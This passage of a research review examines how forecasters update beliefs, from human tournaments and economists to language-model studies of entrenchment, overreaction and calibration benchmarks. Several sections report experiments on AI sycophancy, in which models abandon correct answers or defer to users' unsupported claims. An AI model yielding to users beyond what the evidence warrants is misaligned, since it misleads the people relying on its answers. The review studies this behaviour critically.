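People who made smaller changes also had better first forecasts. Later revisions can't improve a first forecast, so something else must explain this. People whose changes were one standard deviation smaller than average scored 0.12 standard deviations better on their first forecasts, but only 0.04 better on their last. In the final third of a question's life, the size of changes had no relation to accuracy. Small changes therefore seem to be mostly a sign that someone began near the right answer. If the evidence supports 10%, someone who starts at 15%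 has five points to correct, while someone who starts at 50% has forty.

How often people updated was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts but was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last ones, as one would expect if revising helps. However, frequent updaters also logged in more often, opened more news links and knew more about politics, so the benefit may come from following the news closely. People who made small updates opened no more links than others, but they did better on tests of reasoning.

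Atanasov and colleagues used a simulation to test whether taking smaller steps itself makes forecasts more accurate. They kept each person's first forecast, multiplied every later change by the same factor, and scored the last forecast. Smaller changes made scores up to 4% worse, while changes 20% to 30% larger improved them by only 0.3%. About 65% of people would have gained from larger changes and 25% from smaller ones. They therefore warn against simply advising people to take smaller steps.

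The simulation can detect general underreaction, but it only reflects the distance between people's first and last forecasts. Shrinking every change by 30% shrinks that distance by 30%, and any swings in between cancel out. Felix started and finished on 67%, so he would still finish on 67%, and the simulation would miss his flip-flopping.

The kind of question also matters. On 73% of questions, timing mattered and the status quo held, and on many of these the correct forecast falls gradually towards zero. On the remaining questions, the link between small changes and accuracy was only a third as strong and could have been due to chance, though far fewer people had answered enough of them to be included. Atanasov and colleagues argue that their results would hold even if more events had brought change, but this evidence is too weak to establish that. They accept that the pattern may not extend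 to sports or drug trials, where a single result can justify a large revision.

### What training changed

Training was the only factor discussed so far that was randomly assigned. About half the participants took a roughly one-hour course that taught them to start from how often similar events have happened, combine conflicting sources, and update on new information. It didn't tell them to make small changes. The course improved accuracy by about 8% to 10% in each season. In the group of 515, trained people changed their forecasts by an average of 19 points, compared with 22 for untrained people. Trained people also made more forecasts per question (2.2 versus 1.9), although chance could explain that difference.

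Atanasov and colleagues estimate that 29% of the benefit of training came through smaller changes to forecasts, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 55%. They conclude that training made people's changes smaller, "which in turn boosted accuracy". Because training was randomly assigned, the study supports the claim that it affected both the size of changes and accuracy, but not the claim that smaller changes improved accuracy. Someone who learns to start from a base rate will probably make a better first forecast, and so have a better score and less to correct. In the analysis, part of that improvement would count as a benefit of smaller changes. An experiment could separate the effect of smaller changes from that of better first forecasts by giving everyone the same first forecast and limiting how far some people, chosen at random, could move it at once.

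The comparison also has a smaller problem. All 515 people revised their forecasts on at least ten questions, and training may have made people more likely to do so. The trained and untrained people in this group may therefore differ in ways that the original random assignment would have balanced.

### Too much movement on average

The 2019 draft by Augenblick and Rabin applies their movement test to the same tournament. Their data cover 3,408 forecasters and 291 events from 2011 to 2014, with an average of 119 forecasts per person. After adding each outcome as the last point in the series, they found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. Without the outcomes, the excess was 32%, so the final jump to 0% or 100% did not cause it. Movement was excessive for 64% of forecasters, and the tendency was a lasting trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, a person's excess in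 the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with their excess in the second half.

This is compatible with the best forecasters moving in small steps, because most of the excess movement came from other people. Atanasov and colleagues ran a similar test after splitting their forecasters in half by the size of their changes. Movement exceeded the starting uncertainty by an average of only 0.006 per question in the half with smaller changes, compared with 0.074 in the other half. The second figure is large, given that a question starting at 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25.

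People can move too much even though the simulation suggested that they should have moved slightly further, because the simulation depends on the net change and the movement test depends on every change along the way. Suppose the evidence supports a single rise from 50% to 75%, but a forecaster goes to 80%, back to 55% and then to 70%. The forecaster finishes five points short, but has a movement of 0.175 where 0.0625 was warranted.

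Excess movement can occur without overreaction to news. Someone who gives a 70% chance to events that happen only 30% of the time, and never revises, will have an average movement of 0.37 when the outcomes arrive, against a starting uncertainty of 0.21. Careless reporting could also cause excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that random errors would need a standard deviation of 13 points near 50%, and about 8 points on average, to produce the whole excess. They consider errors that large implausible.

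But experts do make errors of that size. The differences between the general practitioners' repeated estimates, described earlier, imply a standard deviation of about 9 points if the errors are normally distributed. A forecaster who remembers their last number should be more consistent than a doctor who fails to recognise a repeated case, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the excess. It could still explain a good part of it, even though the excess is a lasting trait, because some people may always be careless.

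### A baseball algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin also tested statistical forecasts from the baseball website FanGraphs, which estimates each team's chance of winning after every play based on how often teams won from similar situations over about ten years. When Kevin Kouzmanoff of the San Diego Padres tied a 2008 game with a home run in the eighth inning, his team's chance rose from 26.8% to 59.6%. Across 11,753 games, the forecasts moved 7% less than the reduction in uncertainty justified.

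One possible reason is that the game had changed. If teams with a certain lead used to win 90% of the time and now always win, each such game adds 0.01 to movement and 0.09 to uncertainty reduction. Another possible reason is that the algorithm may use information and later drop it. Suppose it knows only the current score, and one team always wins after leading 2–0, but teams in general win 75% of the time when leading 2–1. If that team leads 2–0 and then concedes a run, the algorithm lowers its forecast from 100% to 75%, although the earlier lead is still a reason to forecast 100%. This second error adds movement, so it can't by itself explain the shortfall. Augenblick and Rabin note that the algorithm is still well calibrated, so it is a real example of a system that passes a calibration test but narrowly fails the test comparing movement with uncertainty reduction.

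Their third dataset contains over seven million prices from 286,257 sports events on Betfair, a British betting exchange. Treating prices as probabilities, they found 4.6% too much movement, but only 1.2% after removing trades smaller than 1% of the average trade. With those trades removed, the excess ranged from about zero in basketball to 16% in American football. So prices set by real-money bets came much closer to the theoretical standard than the volunteers' forecasts did.

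An average can be close to the standard even when it combines errors in opposite directions. Augenblick and colleagues found that markets moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near, and these errors could largely cancel out over a whole game.

### Economists who revise too smoothly

Economists often forecast a quantity, such as next year's inflation, and revise the forecast repeatedly until the official figure comes out. The movement test alone isn't enough to judge these forecasts, because a change from 1 to 99 is enormous for a percentage probability but may be trivial for a quantity that could be anywhere between minus a million and a million. Researchers instead check whether one revision predicts the next, which it shouldn't if each forecast already contains all the available information.

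Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of them, successive revisions were positively correlated, so a revision tended to be followed by another in the same direction. Suppose an economist cuts a growth forecast from 2% to 1.6%, then to 1.4% and then to 1.3%, with no news after the first cut. Someone who knew this pattern could have forecast about 1.3% at the time of the first cut. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, suggest that forecasters avoid large, rapid changes because they dislike appearing inconsistent. They also saw possible signs that forecasters move towards the consensus. However, Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, discusses series in which a rise tends to be followed by a fall.

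A second test compares each revision with the error that remains after it. If outcomes tend to be higher than the revised forecast after an upward revision, the revision was too small, and if they tend to be lower, it was too large. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, applied this test to surveys in the United States and other countries and found widespread underreaction. They interpret this as a sign that people have incomplete information, not necessarily that they use the information they have badly.

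*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied the same test to average and individual forecasts in 22 series from two surveys, each with about 40 professional forecasters. The average forecast underreacted in 17 series, while individual forecasters overreacted in 14, though not all of these results were statistically significant. The table gives the slopes for some of the series. A slope of 0.56 means that when the forecast rises by one point, the outcome is on average 0.56 points above the new forecast.

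| Quantity | Slope for the average forecast | Slope for individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in nominal GDP | +0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | +0.71 | −0.16 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Unemployment | +0.82 | +0.34 |

### How an average can underreact when its members overreact

The two results are compatible if forecasters have different information. Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, and it will turn out to be 3%. Each forecaster sees a private estimate with a random error, and the errors are as large as the usual variation in inflation. The best response is to move halfway from 2% towards the private estimate. If everyone does this, the errors cancel out across forecasters, so the average forecast moves to 2.5%, only half the distance to the truth, even though each forecaster has responded correctly.

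Now suppose that everyone overreacts and moves three quarters of the way from 2% to their private estimate. Someone with a private estimate of 4% will forecast 3.5%, when that evidence supports only 3%. But the average forecast moves to 2.75%, which is still too low. These forecasters react 50% more strongly than they should, which is about the size of the overreaction that Bordalo and colleagues estimate. Each person is right to discount their own estimate because it may be wrong. The average of all the estimates is much more reliable and should be discounted much less, but averaging the forecasts keeps each person's discount.

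Another possible explanation is that people revise at different times. Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, find that professionals change their inflation forecasts rarely but by large amounts, so the average forecast could move slowly even when individual revisions are large. This can't be the main explanation in the data that Bordalo and colleagues used, where the share of forecasters who made no revision in a typical quarter was at most 23% and often under 10%.

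Random error is harder to rule out as an explanation. When a forecast is too high by accident, the latest revision is too large and the outcome tends to fall below the forecast, which looks like overreaction. Averaging forecasts removes most of this error. Sung (2021) argues that noise in processing new information and remembering old information can explain both patterns. Bordalo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by comparing errors for one future date with revisions for another, and still found overreaction. Their method removes errors that affect only one date, but not a mood or mistake that affects all of a person's forecasts.

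Forecasters may also exaggerate on purpose to stand out. In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev find that professionals overreact to private information and underreact to public information, but that this bias disappears in forecasts made without strategic incentives. Kučinskas and Peters (2024) similarly find that inflation forecasters underreact to shocks that affect everyone and overreact to individual ones. However, Bordalo and colleagues note that forecasters also overreact in a survey that keeps them anonymous, which counts against the strategic explanation.

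Researchers disagree about whether individuals overreact. Fuhrer analysed individual answers to three surveys and found significant underreaction. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, show that many of the patterns economists find in past forecast errors fail to predict later ones, so a forecaster at the time couldn't have used them to improve. Underreaction in average forecasts has more support than overreaction by individuals, but neither has a fixed size that an evaluator can apply to a new set of questions.

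### Crowd revisions as a standard for AI

These findings matter for studies that judge a language model by comparing its forecast changes with a crowd's, as Yuan and colleagues do. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each reads a different, independent report that is three times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't. Each should go to 75%, so the crowd forecast is also 75%. A model that has read all three reports should multiply its odds by 27 and go to 96%. An evaluator using the crowd as the standard would count this correct update as an overreaction of 21 points. But if the three reports repeat one another, 75% is right and the model has counted the same evidence three times. An evaluator can't determine from the crowd forecast alone whether the reports were independent.

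Delayed revisions cause a similar error. Suppose ten people are at 40% when news arrives that warrants 67%, and a different two of them revise to 67% each day. The crowd average rises to about 45% on the first day and reaches 67% on the fifth. A model that goes to 67% immediately has moved five times as far as the crowd on day one. Such delays are realistic, because people in the tournament analysis made an average of only two forecasts on questions that typically stayed open for about three months. The direction of the crowd's change can also mislead. If weak contrary news arrived on the third day, the average would still rise because people would still be responding to the old news.

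Waiting a week before measuring the crowd's change would reduce the effect of delay, but more news may arrive in the meantime. Waiting also wouldn't correct for evidence that is spread among many people. If a model has read a few articles, a better standard is a crowd of forecasters who have all read the same ones, because they have less private evidence that would be underweighted when their forecasts are averaged.

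An evaluator can also test the crowd before using it. If successive changes in the crowd's forecast are positively correlated, the crowd is probably responding late. On resolved questions, the evaluator can fit a line that predicts the remaining error (the outcome minus the forecast) from the crowd's latest change. A slope of 0.5 would mean that the crowd should have moved one and a half times as far on average. Such slopes often don't hold up later, so the evaluator should estimate the correction on one set of questions and check it on another. Even a correction that passes this check applies only to the average change, so it can't establish that the crowd moved too little in response to a particular article.

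Prices in busy markets may be a better standard, because traders can profit by correcting prices that are slow to adjust. The Betfair results support this for games with heavy betting. But very small trades added most of the excess movement there, so a market where nearly all trades are small could be a much less reliable standard.

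## Checking language models for predictable or unprompted changes of belief

Evaluators can look for changes of belief that shouldn't happen, even when they have no calculated answer, known outcome or reliable crowd forecast to compare against. Under the martingale property, a forecaster's next change should average zero, whatever they knew beforehand. A forecaster who has learned nothing new has little reason to change their forecast at all.

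In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether models that learn from examples in a prompt change their predictions without new evidence. They showed models ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4 50 flips of a biased coin and had them generate more flips. The generated flips carry no information about the coin, so a Bayesian's predictions, averaged over many generated sequences, must stay where the 50 real flips left them. Most of the models stayed within the expected range over 25 generated flips, but they drifted more often over 100. With random numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short descriptions of patients. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that long sequences are a harsh test because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of drifting at each flip has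 a 22% chance of doing so within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100.

### Changes of mind while reasoning

He and colleagues used the same principle to study models that reason about a question in writing. They obtained a probability at each step of the reasoning and calculated the Martingale Score, which is the slope of the line that predicts each change in probability from the probability before the change. With a slope of 0.04, the gap between a belief of 80% and a belief of 20% widens by an average of 2.4 points at the next step, which indicates entrenchment. A negative slope would indicate overreaction.

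The study tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments), and whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned alone or debated a copy of itself. In some runs a system prompt told the model to consider that it might be wrong, and in others to argue only for what it already believed. The table averages the slopes that He and colleagues report for the six models reasoning alone.

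| Question | No system prompt | "You may be wrong" | "Argue for your belief" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

Of the 54 slopes behind these averages, 51 are positive. The three negative ones all come from paper review with the instruction to argue for the existing belief, which should produce positive slopes.

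These slopes are small, but each applies to a single step of reasoning. Suppose a model starts at 40% on one question and 60% on another. If the slope stayed constant for ten steps, the 20-point gap would grow to 29 points at the average slope for forecasting (0.037) and to 53 points at the average for ChangeMyView (0.102). Debate removed the pattern in forecasting, where none of the 18 slopes was reliably different from zero, but not in paper review, where the debate slopes averaged 0.14. However, a debate step may contain much more text than a step of solitary reasoning.

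He and colleagues also compared the slopes with accuracy. In forecasting, combinations of model, prompt and reasoning method with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. For models reasoning alone, a slope of zero corresponded to a score slightly better than 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%, and a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score worse than 0.25. The researchers didn't find this link in paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as the truth. The models tested were weak forecasters, so the link might not hold among models that forecast well.

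### The judge's part in the score

In this study, GPT-4o acted as a judge, reading each model's reasoning and assigning the probabilities. He and colleagues chose this method because models' own statements of confidence are often unreliable. But they told the judge to report its own belief after each step, as an independent observer, instead of the belief that the reasoning expressed. The first number was the judge's belief before it read any reasoning. So the score partly measures how much one model's writing changes another model's belief. A one-sided argument could shift the judge's belief in a predictable direction even if the belief of the model that wrote it never changed.

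The judge also received all the steps at once. If its early numbers are biased even slightly towards the conclusion it was shown, they will predict the later changes, and the slope will be positive even for a perfect reasoner. An evaluator could prevent this by asking for each number before revealing the next step.

Other judge models' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and those of two people, who each rated about twenty problems, correlated at 0.88 and 0.72. This agreement suggests that GPT-4o measured the level of the beliefs reasonably well. But the slope depends on changes in belief, and every judge worked from the same instructions, so they could share errors. Independent random errors can't explain the positive slopes, because they push the slope below zero. A judge that is too easily swayed, however, could explain both the slopes and their link with accuracy, since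 the Brier scores use the same judge's ratings.

Reasoning also differs from other evidence because it gives the model no new information. An ideal Bayesian would see the implications of what it already knows immediately, but a real reasoner has to work them out, so its first guess may be too close to 50%. Suppose a model's first guess is 60% on questions where the right forecast is 80%, and 40% on questions where it is 20%. If reasoning takes it to the right forecasts, the slope is 2, far steeper than anything in the study, yet the expected Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16 because the reasoning corrects a poor first guess. He and colleagues note that they studied only internal reasoning and left responses to outside evidence for later work. Their results are good evidence that these models' reasoning tends to change their beliefs in a predictable direction, but we can infer little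 from them about how the models would respond to news.

### Models that receive new results

Akke and colleagues ran both the slope test and the movement test on models that did receive new evidence. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three Chinese models searched for the best combination of options in problems such as choosing the conditions for a chemical reaction or the amino acids at four sites in a protein. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a few experiments and saw the results, which came from existing data. A judge model then read that model's reasoning and estimated the probability that each option, such as a particular solvent, belonged to the best combination. Akke and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the experiments each model chose, and these had a correlation of 0.76 with the judge's estimates.

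After the noise correction, the simulated rational agent passed the tests, but the language models still failed. The researchers had matched the simulated noise to their estimate for the models, so the correction also subtracted about 0.025 per round from the models' measured movement. The remaining movement still exceeded what the gain in certainty justified, and the corrected slope was also negative. Both results held in every round. The movement correction also subtracts genuine reversals, so if anything it understates the models' excess movement.

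Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones. The models still overreacted about as much when the researchers hid the chemistry by renaming the options after things like cars and animals, which left no relevant knowledge to be overconfident about. This suggests that the large early changes were not just corrections of overconfident starting beliefs about chemistry.

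The judge may still account for some of the effect. The estimated beliefs were overconfident compared with the full data, and Akke and colleagues couldn't tell whether the overconfidence came from the models or the judge. If the judge scored enthusiasm about the latest result as near-certainty, a model would appear to overreact. The models' choices showed the same pattern, but a sensible experimenter may try different options each round without changing any beliefs.

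One study therefore found entrenchment and the other overreaction. Noise can't explain the difference, because correcting for it would make He and colleagues' slopes more positive. Akke and colleagues suggest the findings are complementary, with models becoming entrenched when they have only their own reasoning and overreacting when data arrive. This explanation fits both sets of results, but the studies also used different models, judges and questions. Giving the same models the same questions with and without new data would test it directly.

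### What a user's disagreement is worth

Users often tell a model that it is wrong without saying why. Their disagreement is evidence, and its strength depends on who they are. Suppose a model puts the chance of a dockworkers' strike at 60%, and a user doubts that there will be one. If users voice such doubts in 50% of the cases where no strike follows and 40% of the cases where one does, the likelihood ratio for a strike is 0.8, and the forecast should fall to 55%. If the user sits on the union's negotiating committee, and members voice doubts in 60% of the cases without a strike and 10% of the cases with one, the forecast should fall to 20%. When either user repeats the doubt more firmly, the forecast should hardly change, because someone who doubted a strike a minute ago would probably say so again whether or not one is coming.

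*Sycophancy* usually means deferring to users more than the evidence warrants. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that sycophancy can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly, if they treat the model's replies as independent evidence.

Many experiments on sycophancy have the user support a wrong answer and count how often the model adopts it. The prompt doesn't reveal that the researchers chose a wrong answer on purpose, so adopting it can be rational given the information the model has. To judge whether the model changed its answer too easily, the evaluator has to know how much weight the user's disagreement deserved. One solution is to state in the prompt how reliable the user is.

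### Stubborn and yielding at once

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how a language model responds to advice from an invented second model. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave the two answers. A second prompt then described another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, whose answer was the same as Gemma's, the other option, or blank. Half the time the second prompt also hid Gemma's first answer, which is impossible with people because they remember what they said. This let the researchers separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having already committed to an answer.

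With two options, a Bayesian should switch answers only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its confidence in its first answer. The table compares this rule with what Gemma did when the adviser disagreed and Gemma couldn't see its first answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | A Bayesian switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% (so never) | 77% |
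| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the clearest evidence that Gemma yields to mere disagreement. The prompt stated that 50% accuracy was chance level, so the advice carried no information, yet Gemma usually gave up answers it had held with up to 77% confidence. Across all levels of advice accuracy, disagreement lowered its confidence by 2.58 times the correct amount on average, while agreement raised it by only 1.1 times the correct amount. Gemma was therefore overreacting mainly to disagreement rather than to advice in general.

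Seeing its own first answer had the opposite effect on Gemma. When given contrary advice, it switched answers 85% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible. The next table shows how many percentage points its final confidence in the first answer was above or below the Bayesian value.

| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 0 | +21 |
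| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

In the top row, seeing its own answer made Gemma 21 points too confident, although the answer added no new information. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was simply copying the answer in the prompt. When the prompt attributed that answer to a different model, the effect disappeared, and Gemma changed its answer about as often as when no answer was visible. Gemma seems to have treated its own earlier answer as a reason to believe it.

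A model can be both stubborn and yielding because it makes two separate errors. It counts its own earlier answers as evidence, and it gives a contrary answer too much weight. In an ordinary chat those earlier answers stay in view, so the two errors partly cancel. That is why the bottom right figure is only 9 points, even though disagreement still had about twice its proper effect there. GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model made both errors. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence.

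The form of the evidence may also matter. A model has to interpret a news report to see that it counts against a forecast, whereas a user's claim that "the answer is A" needs no interpretation. A model could therefore miss the significance of a report that undermines its forecast and still give way to a user who offers no reason. The effect of visible answers may also contribute to the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, since a model that reasons in writing can see everything it has argued so far. If so, presenting the reasoning as another model's work should reduce the entrenchment.

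The adviser in this experiment was another model, so the results don't show whether users get special treatment.

### Users compared with other sources

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tested whether models' probabilities depend on who holds an opinion. They asked six models, most of them small, for probabilities in three tasks: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was acceptable in a given country. The prompt contained no opinion, a named person's opinion, or the same opinion as the user's own ("I believe"). Replacing the named person with the user multiplied the odds of the answer that the opinion favoured by 3.2 for the smallest model, a Llama with one billion parameters, and by 1.9 for a Llama with three billion. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the factor was 1.07, enough to move a forecast from 50% to about 52%.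 GPT-4o-mini was affected more by the presence of an opinion, which multiplied the odds by 1.38, than by its attribution to the user, which multiplied them by a further 1.08.

To judge whether these shifts were irrational, Atwell and colleagues checked each model's stated posterior against its other estimates. The model gave a prior and the probability of a piece of evidence if the outcome was true and if it was false, and the researchers used Bayes's rule to calculate a posterior from these numbers. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the models' stated posteriors typically missed the calculated value by 20 to 45 points. Adding the user's opinion changed the typical error by no more than 6 points, and reduced it for some models. The opinion necessarily increased the error when it raised a posterior that was already too high, but usually reduced the error by accident when the posterior was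 too low. The calculation also leaves out the user's opinion, so this standard treats every opinion as worthless, even when the user knows something relevant.

Atwell and colleagues then trained the smallest Llama model on whichever of its own answers best agreed with Bayes's rule. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from a factor of 3.2 to 1.13. But the model became more deferential to other people. A named person's opinion, which had made almost no difference before training, now nearly doubled the odds.

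*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that this kind of deference is part of a model's general tendency to revise its answers when the prompt contains new information. The study tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. Each model got multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, with an added claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from a user than from a neutral third party, but far more often when it came from a source that seemed credible, such as an expert or a lookup tool. The higher a source's stated accuracy, the more often the models followed it. When a user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

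The prospect of pleasing the user seems to explain little of this. In one version, the prompt said that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's claim had about the same effect as when the user would read the answer. However, a habit learned by pleasing people in training could persist when there is nobody to please, so this result doesn't rule out approval as the origin of the behaviour.

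If deference to users and openness to good evidence have a common source, reducing one may reduce the other. Shapira and colleagues measured both on questions where half the claims were correct and would have fixed a mistake.

| Model | Adopted the user's claim | Adopted a reliable source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 by the usual measure, but it also kept its answer almost as often when a reliable source contradicted it (73%) as when a user did (79%). Sonnet 5 distinguished more sharply between the two, rejecting 22% of users' claims and 2% of reliable sources' claims. System prompts that warned the models against sycophancy also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, and the decline in sycophancy had a correlation of 0.87 with the decline in accepting those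 corrections.

To look for a shared cause inside the models, Shapira and colleagues studied two small models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public. Out of several billion weights, they selected the 1,000 that contributed most to sycophantic answers without mattering much for ordinary ones, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, and performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. But the models also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools, even though the researchers hadn't used such examples to choose the weights. When they repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. The overlap is therefore substantial but far from complete, so it may be possible to reduce sycophancy without making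 a model less likely to accept valid corrections.

Adoption rates can't show whether any single refusal to switch answers was a mistake. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is 99% sure of its answer and then meets a contrary claim from a source that is right 90% of the time should lower its confidence to about 92% and keep its answer. An evaluator who records only the final choice would miss this correct update. Asking the model for a probability before and after the claim would distinguish a model that weighs the source properly from one that ignores it.

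## How language models revise a forecast after one more piece of evidence

Real news doesn't come with a stated accuracy, so a test that uses it needs another way to decide how far a forecast should move. In EvolveCast, Yuan and colleagues ask a language model for a forecast before and after a news item, and judge the change against the Metaculus crowd's change over the same period.

The test covers 203 yes/no questions from after October 2023, each with at least 100 forecasts. Yuan and colleagues used the comments under each question to find moments when news might have arrived. For each comment, they searched for articles from the preceding week and kept the one most similar to the comment. This produced 1,613 pairs of a question and an article, about eight per question. They checked 20 pairs by hand and judged that 90% of the articles were relevant and newer than the question.

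The model answers each pair of question and article twice, in separate prompts. The first prompt contains the question and gives the day it opened as today's date. The second moves the date forward to the day of the article and adds the article's headline. Each time, the model predicts yes or no and rates the likelihood from 1 to 10, which the researchers convert to a probability. They also calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer and got similar results.

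The table shows how often the model's stated forecast and the crowd's both rose, both fell or both stayed the same. The ordinary and reasoning versions of each model have the same basic design, but DeepSeek trained the reasoning versions to work through a problem in writing before answering.

| Model | Ordinary, latest headline | Reasoning, latest headline | Reasoning, all headlines so far |
|---|---|---|---|
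| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 24% | 25% | 26% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 22% | 34% | 30% |

Picking one of the three directions at random would match the crowd a third of the time, so even the best of these results are barely above chance. Yuan and colleagues also compared the size of the changes by averaging the squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's, which gave results equivalent to a typical gap of 15 to 17 points. The models' forecasts were further from the crowd's after the news than before it.

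The models did better when the prompt asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. In that version, the Llama reasoning model matched the crowd 49% of the time with one headline and 44% with all of them. More headlines didn't help here either, and in the main test they made the two larger models change their forecasts more often when the crowd hadn't changed its own.

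### Did the models underreact?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models revise their forecasts too little. They suggest that what a model learned in training outweighs a short piece of news in the prompt, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The matching rule accounts for some of the poor results on direction. The rule has a threshold for ignoring small changes, but Yuan and colleagues set it at zero for stated forecasts, so even a slight change in the crowd's forecast counts as movement. The model can answer only in steps of about ten points. Suppose a model's forecast always equals the crowd's, but is rounded to the nearest ten points. If the crowd goes from 41% to 44%, the model answers 4 both times and the rule counts a mismatch. A three-point change crosses a rounding boundary only 30% of the time, so this model would match the crowd in 30% of such cases. The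 question that asks only about direction avoids this problem, which may partly explain why the models did better on it.

Rounding can't explain everything, because a typical gap of 15 to 17 points can't arise if the models and the crowd both made only small changes. Either the crowd sometimes moved a long way and the models didn't follow, or the models moved a long way themselves and weren't conservative. The squared difference doesn't show which happened, because if the crowd rises by 10 points, a model that stays put and a model that rises by 20 have the same error. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, notes that the study doesn't directly compare how far the models moved with how far the crowd did.

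The answers about direction only partly support the claim. The two larger models often answered "still", but the smallest often answered "up" when the crowd had moved down or not moved at all, and Yuan and colleagues describe smaller models as noisy and prone to overreact. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found that models with seven or eight billion parameters raised their forecasts when given balanced articles on the topic, which is also hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to move.

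A model that moved less than the crowd may have been right to. The crowd's change runs from the day the question opened to the day of the article, and can reflect weeks of other news. A model that sees only the latest headline has less reason to move. Giving it all the headlines should reduce this disadvantage, so the lack of improvement is the best evidence that the models use news badly. But headlines leave out most of what an article reports, as well as anything the forecasters learned elsewhere. The models' training cutoffs aren't public, so they may also have read some of the news in training. In that case the first forecast would already reflect it, and the second should hardly change.

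The crowd's numbers are not plain probabilities either. Yuan and colleagues take the probability *P* that the crowd gave to the correct outcome and rescale it with the formula

*h* = 1/(1 + e^(−log₂(2*P*))).

The formula leaves 50% unchanged but turns 90% into 70% and 100% into 73%. A rise from 50% to 90% therefore counts as 20 points instead of 40, which makes underreaction harder to detect. The formula could also distort the results on direction. If the model's number is always the probability of yes, as the paper defines it, then a model and a crowd that agreed would appear to move in opposite directions on questions that resolved no.

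The study therefore shows that these small models followed the crowd poorly, but not that they consistently moved too little.

### Judging an update by the crowd or by the outcome

Yuan and colleagues prefer the crowd as a benchmark because scoring against a single outcome can reward unjustified certainty. If a rumour justifies a forecast of 70% and the event happens, a model that jumped to 100% scores better than one that moved to 70%.

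A proper score corrects this, but it may take many questions to do so. Suppose the news justifies going from 40% to 67%, and a model goes only to 50%. Its expected Brier score is 0.028 worse than that of a model that updates correctly, but luck makes the difference vary by about 0.16 from question to question. The average difference would reach two standard errors after about 130 independent questions. With 203 questions, an evaluator could detect errors of about 13 points, and detecting errors half that size would take four times as many questions. The 1,613 pairs add little information because they share only 203 outcomes.

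The crowd's forecast is a much less noisy standard than a single outcome, and it is often more accurate than a model's. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models' forecasts with prices on the prediction market Manifold on the date each model's training data ended. The models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's.

When a crowd knows more than a model, comparing their forecasts can be fair while comparing how much each forecast changed is misleading. Suppose both start at 50% and a headline justifies 60%. The crowd has also read a second report, which takes its forecast to 80% half the time and to 40% the other half. A model that sees only the headline should say 60%, which also minimizes the average squared distance from the crowd's forecast. But the model moves 10 points each time while the crowd moves 20 on average, and they move in opposite directions half the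 time. An evaluator who compared only the changes would wrongly conclude that the model underreacts and often moves in the wrong direction.

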